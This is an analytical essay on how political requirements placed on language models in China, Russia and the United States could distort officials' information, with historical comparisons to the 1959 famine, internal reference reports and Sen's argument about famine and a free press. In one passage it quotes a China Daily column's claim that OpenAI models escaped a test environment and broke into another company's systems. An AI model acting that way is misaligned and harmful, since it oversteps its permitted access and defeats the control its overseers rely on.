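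DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 share some errors but not others. Colville cites tests by the research platform SpeechMap.ai in which R1 refused or evaded questions more often than Qwen3 in each of three languages. In English, Qwen3 answered around 60 percent of the sensitive questions openly. But when Qwen3 did defend the official position, it did so in much the same way as R1, for example by presenting government information as the most reliable evidence. A ministry that compared the two would catch some of R1's omissions, but it could mistake their agreement for confirmation when both gave the official version.

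A foreign model would be a more useful check. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had DeepSeek, Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok rate how acceptable people's conduct was in various situations. DeepSeek differed most from the others when the question was in Mandarin and the situation involved institutions, as in cases of corruption. The comparison was exploratory, and a difference in ratings doesn't show which model is right, but the result suggests that foreign models would disagree with DeepSeek most on a subject where planners need a second opinion. The rule on filed models excludes them from general government tasks, because the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots to the public in mainland China. American models are also not fully independent of official text, since Waight and colleagues found that they describe China's government more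 favourably in Chinese than in English.

Specialist systems that work from records may be a better check than another chatbot. In an October 2026 article that Cowhig translated, Lü Jingsheng describes a monitoring platform in Yuechi county, Sichuan, that flagged a nursing home for spending 20 percent more per resident than the county average. The platform did this by comparing payments, without relying on anyone's opinion of the home. Investigators found that the home's deputy director had invented care subsidies. Cowhig cautions that the results of such systems depend on who controls the data and decides what counts as abnormal. A system set up to detect stolen subsidies will not necessarily be set up to detect exaggerated growth figures, especially if the county's superiors are pleased with them.

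### Internal reference reports

China's leaders have always had other sources of information than what the public may read. Journalists at state media write them internal reference reports, or *neican*, about corruption, strikes, accidents and other matters that censors keep out of the news. If these reports are accurate, a minister can discover an error even when every model in his ministry repeats it.

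In *Elite Information in China*, Schoenhals (1985) pieced together how *Neibu Cankao*, the most important of these bulletins, worked. The state news agency Xinhua had probably published it since 1951, for perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 readers. Rules from 1953 required reporters to cover problems in carrying out Party policy, the public mood, natural disasters and other matters unsuitable for open reporting, and to give facts without opinions or demands.

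However, the rules protected provincial leaders. A reporter could send a report on a county committee's failings straight to the head office in Beijing, but he had to show a report on a provincial committee's problems to that committee first. If the committee disagreed, he could still send the report, but he had to attach the committee's view. So a reporter in 1959 had to tell the most powerful people in the province before he could accuse them of hiding a famine.

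A Xinhua reporter stationed in Xinyang during the famine saw corpse after corpse in the ditches from a long-distance bus. He had also seen what happened to people who told the truth, and later asked his colleague Yang Jisheng, "how could I dare to write an internal reference report?" Yang included the conversation in *Tombstone*, his history of the famine, and Facts and Details' *XINYANG INCIDENT* reproduces the passage. On 8 December 1959, while people in Xinyang were starving, *Neibu Cankao* carried a report on pig breeding at a commune in Hebei. Schoenhals records that the report came with a letter from Mao urging Party leaders to consider expanding pig breeding on a grand scale.

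The bulletin could also alarm leaders unnecessarily. In February 1959 Mao told provincial and city Party secretaries that its reports of unrest at Beijing University in 1957 had been exaggerated and had frightened him. He suggested that the reports had contributed to the decision to launch the Anti-Rightist Campaign, and warned the secretaries not to simply trust *Neibu Cankao*. The bulletin may therefore have helped start the purge that later stopped officials, and at least one reporter, from keeping leaders informed.

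Accurate reports did not help when Mao was unwilling to accept them. In 1962 he rebuked Xinhua for running too many favourable reports on "responsibility systems", experiments that gave rural households more control over their farming, and had the reports stopped. China adopted such systems nationwide about two decades later. The Moscow Times quotes Thurston, a scholar of the Great Leap, as saying that Mao refused to change his policies for a long time after he knew about the famine. If she is right, better reports in 1959 would have saved fewer lives than Fan and colleagues' analysis implies.

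The system still exists, but it may be getting less frank. Kang's *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, an Associated Press report from October 2022, draws on interviews with a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists. One academic described an expert whose internal report proposed a call between the Chinese and Ukrainian foreign ministers, which took place about a week later. A colleague suggested that he next recommend a call between the two presidents, but he answered that he would never be able to write another report if he did. Most of these accounts are anonymous, and people whose reports still reach Xi Jinping have little reason to talk to a foreign news agency.

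The early coronavirus outbreak shows how such reports can mislead officials without being false. Liao Jun, a Xinhua reporter, assured the public that the disease did not spread between people, while alerting Beijing to a dangerous new illness in a confidential report. But she had also publicly reported the arrest of eight "rumormongers", who were doctors warning one another, and her story discouraged others from speaking. The political scientist Dali Yang told Kang that her internal reports ultimately persuaded officials that the outbreak was under control.

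Internal reports also increasingly draw on the internet, and some consist largely of social media posts. A model that assesses policy from public feedback would draw on many of the same posts. If a planner checked the model's assessment against an internal report, the two might therefore agree because censors had removed the same complaints from the posts that both used.

Models probably can't learn much from the internal reports, because the state classifies them as secrets and the guidelines prohibit putting secrets into unclassified models. The shared models that provinces run for their counties are meant for an unclassified government network. If officials follow the rules, the training data for those models will include plenty of articles from the *People's Daily* but none of the secret reports that its journalists write for the leadership.

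### Whether officials have a less restricted model

The Chinese state has long given officials information it keeps from the public, so giving them a less restricted model would fit that practice. Building one would also be technically easy, since the smaller models DeepSeek made from R1 already restrict very few answers. There is no public evidence that any Chinese government body has such a model.

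The best-known special model for the state is more doctrinal than the public models. In 2024 a research institute under China's internet regulator introduced a chatbot trained on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. Users can choose among several knowledge bases, and the chatbot can summarise, translate and draft text, according to Tom's Hardware. According to a news report reposted by iSideWith, the model was then in use at a research centre under the regulator and might later be released more widely. Another special model, Qingjian, comes from Southeast University and helps the Party's discipline inspectors handle cases and interpret policy. Lü's description does not mention access to censored material.

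Governments that run their own copy of a public model escape some controls. Guangzhou put DeepSeek's open-source model on a private government network, as Jiang, Li and Yuan (2025) report in *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*. China Media Project points out that a developer can't update a copy on someone else's computers, so the copy misses the latest propaganda guidance and news. But the copy still keeps the restrictions in its weights, and under the guidelines a government should also add its own filters.

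The lack of public evidence that officials use a less restricted model is only weak evidence that they don't, because such a model would most likely run on a classified system. The guidelines leave classified systems to the national secrecy authority and say only that departments should introduce models there "steadily". Outsiders don't know which models the top leadership's staff use, whether any of those models can search internal reports, or how often officials act on the answers. They also don't know how the shared provincial models respond to questions about false statistics, but a researcher with an ordinary county login could test this.

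If a frank model exists, access to it may depend on rank. Xinhua now sorts its internal reports into four tiers, from a bulletin for the Politburo Standing Committee and a few other officials down to a weekly selection of milder items for county cadres. If access to models were tiered in a similar way, a Politburo member could ask a frank model whether the harvest figures were plausible, while the county official who had to meet the grain target would get a restricted one.

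## Whether the problem is confined to one-party states

An American or Russian official who asks a chatbot about a policy also depends on choices strangers made about its training. If every model reflects the outlook of its makers or its government, people who warn about Chinese models are blaming one country for a fault found in all models.

*Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), a column by Li Yang in the state-run China Daily, makes a similar argument in reply to a Guardian article that warned Britain against cheap Chinese AI. Li lists security failures by American models, including OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, and points to surveillance by Western governments. Li adds that anyone can download and inspect many Chinese models, while Western governments buy closed systems and come to depend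 on "a handful of suppliers". The point about suppliers is fair, but Li doesn't mention censorship, and a model that escapes a test environment may still give a planner accurate information about unemployment.

The Chinese government's formal position, set out in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, is that countries supplying AI to others should respect the recipients' sovereignty and obey their laws. On this view, each state may decide which values the models on its territory express.

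### How models judge political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models from eight countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. Asking a model directly for its political opinions is less reliable, because the answers change easily with the wording of the question.

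The ratings depended on both the language and the developer's region. American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably.

Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Baidu's model rated figures associated with central planning higher than other Chinese models did, but this is weak evidence that it would recommend setting up communes, as China did in 1958. Buyl and colleagues could not tell what caused any of these differences.

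Newer studies suggest that American models do not simply share their government's outlook. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' positions on United Nations resolutions with those of the Security Council's five permanent members. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were all further from the United States than from any of the other four, and DeepSeek was closest to France. The instructions gave the models no national role, so these positions may just reflect the humanitarian language in the resolutions. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), most models supported posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans, who were in power, which is the opposite of what we would expect if American models took their views from the government of the day.

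Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, found a bias that could mislead a Western planner. He had four models rate international economic and security policies, changing only which power was said to support each one. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policy substantially lower when the supporter was China or Russia than when it was the United States or the European Union. DeepSeek was the main exception. The supporter's identity is sometimes relevant, as with a shared data network, and the models did mention data security and surveillance in their explanations. But an official asking whether a trade rule would work could get a worse answer because China supported it.

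Western models also have political leanings, and Waight and colleagues found that they even repeat some of Beijing's positions when answering in Chinese. But no law required Google to favour one kind of politician or xAI to favour another, and an official who asks both Gemini and Grok has some chance of noticing each model's leanings.

### When a state wants its own model

Buyl and colleagues think their results may persuade governments to encourage home-grown models that reflect local culture, particularly where people speak languages with little text online. Wanting such models is reasonable, because a model trained mostly on English may know little about a country's land law or religious customs. The developers of Germany's Teuken, for example, wanted it to reflect European values.

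A required value matters for planning if it could change the model's answer to a question that someone can settle by counting. For example, a state may want its model to put family duty first when discussing care for the elderly. If the same rule changes the model's estimate of how many elderly people live alone, the planner is worse off.

In July 2026, Russia's State Duma passed a bill that would write such values into law. Lidings' *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* summarises Article 6, which creates two categories of large model, "sovereign" and "national". Models in both categories must have a Russian developer, use Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Their developers can get state support. According to Interfax (2026), the government may also decide in which cases state information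 systems can use only these models. Meduza (2026) reports that Russian companies criticised the bill, but the clause on values survived. The bill was due to take effect on 1 September if the upper house and the president approved it.

A Russian presidential decree of 2022 lists traditional values that include patriotism, strong families, mercy and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Most of them would not distort a budget forecast. But the list also includes "historical memory", which a cautious developer could take to cover how a model discusses the Soviet famine of 1932–33. That famine killed millions after Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain.

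A national model may contain foreign parts with an open licence. The law firm Denuo cites Qwen and DeepSeek as examples that businesses already build on. A ministry in Moscow could therefore use a model that inherits Chinese restrictions and adds Russian ones. An industry source cited by Meduza says that GigaChat, the state bank Sberbank's own model, meets the criteria for a sovereign model. In the 2024 tests by Buyl and colleagues, GigaChat and the other Russian models already rated figures associated with traditional morality relatively favourably, so the law may mostly confirm what developers were doing.

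The United Arab Emirates has backed a model, Jais, without making the country's values a legal test of this kind. Jais comes from G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser. Jais and Silma, a Saudi model, rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities lower than models from other regions did. Both models were small, and neither the ratings nor the ownership proves that an official asked for the lower ratings.

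### The American order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

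China's leaders would have benefited in 1958 from an adviser that followed the order's truth-seeking principle. But the order also names DEI as a dogma, and defines it to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some people hold these ideas as political beliefs, but economists also test them, for example by sending employers identical job applications under different names. Suppose a housing official asks why banks reject Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income. Discrimination is one possible reason, and differences in savings or credit history are others. A model trained to leave out discrimination would give the official a worse answer.

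The order has limits that the Chinese rules lack. It does not regulate models in the private market, and it allows ideological judgments that the user asks for or can readily see, so a company can comply by disclosing its model's instructions. One of its examples is also a real failure of accuracy, an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But a commentary published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that Trump's AI orders politicize the technology. Trump's complaint about "woke Marxist lunacy", quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), makes it harder to read the order as a neutral demand for accuracy.

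The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about hidden instructions, content filters and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance contains no test questions or pass mark. It exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

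The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, at first proposed a stricter rule than the order's. The draft in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) barred contractors from intentionally building in "partisan or ideological judgments", without the order's exception for judgments that users can see. It also let the government test a model at any time against benchmarks that it did not have to disclose, so a developer would have to guess what officials dislike, much as a cautious Chinese company does.

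Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft of the GSA's AI clause, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it no longer bans ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time.

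A day later, on 20 October, the Pentagon took the opposite approach in a memo that calls compliance with both principles mandatory and gives purchasing staff contract language to enforce them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The same company may therefore face a neutrality requirement in a Pentagon contract but none in GSA's standard clause.

| | China | United States | Russia |
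|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer generative AI to the public; government departments that provide model services | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Developers that want sovereign or national status |
| What the rules require | Core socialist values; answers free of 31 listed risks | Truthful and neutral answers, with wording that varies by agency | Russian law and traditional values |
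| How officials or companies test | At least 2,000 questions, with a pass mark of 90%, and two tests of refusals | Vendors' documents and the government's own tests, with no common pass mark | A check for compliance |
| What happens on failure | No launch, or removal from the market | Suspension or loss of the contract, and some of the cost of removing the model | No state support, and possible exclusion from some state systems |

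An American developer that fails to meet its government's requirements loses a large customer but can keep selling the same model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese developer loses the right to offer its model to the public at all. GSA's clause also caps the American developer's liability for removing the model at 25 percent of the order. The American rules could still affect models outside government if a company finds it cheaper to change its model for all customers than to maintain a separate version for federal agencies.

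### Sen on famine and a free press

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that the difference between political systems lies in whether people can contradict a wrong adviser. The Indian economist Amartya Sen made the classic case for this view, arguing from the early 1980s that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press.

According to Sen, famines seldom threaten more than a tenth of a population, so even a poor government can usually prevent one by handing out food or paying people for public works, provided it learns of the danger in time and wants to act. Newspapers provide the information, and elections give rulers, who do not starve in famines themselves, a reason to act because they can lose office over one.

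Sen mainly compares India and China. In 1943, under British rule, two to three million people died in Bengal while the authorities played the famine down. In August *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, printed photographs of the victims, and its editorials that October helped force the government to expand relief. India has had serious droughts since independence in 1947 but no famine on that scale. China, which did more than India for its people's health in ordinary years, had the deadliest famine of the century. Sen liked to quote Mao, who told thousands of officials in 1962 that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening below. Mao was right about the information problem, though by democracy he meant discussion within the Party.

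Critics have found exceptions, including Malawi, which had held free elections since 1994. Its government sold almost all its grain reserve before a poor maize harvest in 2001. Official estimates of root crops were far too high, which hid the shortage. Churches and charities raised the alarm that autumn, but the president declared a disaster only in February 2002, after people had begun to die. As in China in 1958, the government acted on inflated harvest figures, even though Malawi was a democracy with independent newspapers. Malawi's famine was much smaller, though. The higher estimates put deaths at a few thousand in a country of 11 million, a death rate roughly a hundredth of the lowest estimate for China's famine.

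Sen's defenders can answer that Malawi's democracy was not yet functioning, but if every famine counts as proof that a democracy was not functioning, Sen's claim becomes true by definition. Another difficulty is that democracies tend to be richer, and rich countries rarely have famines under any system. China has had none since 1961, without competitive elections or a free press.

Sen also conceded that a free press is much better at exposing sudden disasters than ordinary misery. In 1989 he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's death rate was 12 per thousand people and China's was 7. In India's population of 781 million, that difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year, few of which made the front page. Every eight years, India had more of these extra deaths than China had in its famine.

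The strongest evidence for Sen's mechanism comes from India's states, which share a political system. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared them between 1958 and 1992 and found that when harvests fell, governments distributed more food in states where more people read newspapers. So the press probably helps, though it doesn't guarantee that a government will act in time.

### Whether rival models could do the same job

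*The Statesman* gathered new evidence by sending photographers into the streets of Calcutta. A language model can supply published facts that a rival model omits, but it could not have corrected Malawi's root crop estimates unless somebody had counted the crop.

Newspapers also put pressure on a government because a minister knows that voters have read the same front page. A chatbot answers each person separately, so even if a million people ask about a grain shortage and get honest answers, none of them knows what the others were told, and the minister may not know either.

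A calculation separates the two effects. Let p be the chance in any month that someone exposes an error, and q the chance that the government then acts on it. If each month is independent of the last, the error lasts an average of 1 / (p × q) months. The numbers below are invented.

| Chance of exposure each month (p) | Government acts 10% of the time (q) | Government acts 80% of the time (q) |
|---|---|---|
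| 10% | 100 months | 12.5 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 2.5 months |
| 100% | 10 months | 1.3 months |

Rival models can raise p, and a rise from 10 to 50 percent means the error lasts one-fifth as long under either government. That is a good reason for a one-party state to let its planners use several models. But rival models do little to raise q. Even if someone exposes the error every month, the less responsive government takes ten months to correct it.

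Elected leaders also dislike bad figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the numbers. Other statisticians could have learned from the dismissal to keep quiet, as Chinese officials did from the purge of 1957. But newspapers reported it the same day, former heads of the bureau defended her, and a month later the bureau published a preliminary revision that cut its job count by 911,000. A model that searches American news can find both the president's claim and the replies. A Chinese model that searches only the domestic web would have more trouble finding Zhang Dandan's estimate of youth unemployment.

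The number of models matters less than who can punish their developers. Chinese developers compete hard, but they all answer to the same regulator. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) calls this "managed pluralism", an appearance of diversity that companies create under conditions set by the state.

### A democracy with one supplier

A democratic government could lose much of this advantage by buying its models from a single company. If every agency drafted its briefings with the same model, the briefings would all share its omissions. Reporters and opposition parties could still object to the resulting policy, but they would seldom see the briefing, so they might not discover an omission until the policy failed. Buyl and colleagues recommend that regulators prevent monopolies and require developers to be open about their design choices, and they warn that a government could abuse a rule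 that enforces "neutrality".

The American government has shown how much pressure it can put on a supplier. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a supply chain risk after the company refused to back down over concerns that the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In August a California judge found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

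That dispute was about how the military may use a model, not about the model's answers on policy. Other suppliers could still conclude that displeasing the government is expensive, and a company that got most of its income from federal contracts would have the most to fear. Anthropic could sue the government, win one of its two cases and keep its other customers. A Chinese developer in a similar dispute would face courts that answer to the Party and a regulator that can keep the developer's model from the whole Chinese public.
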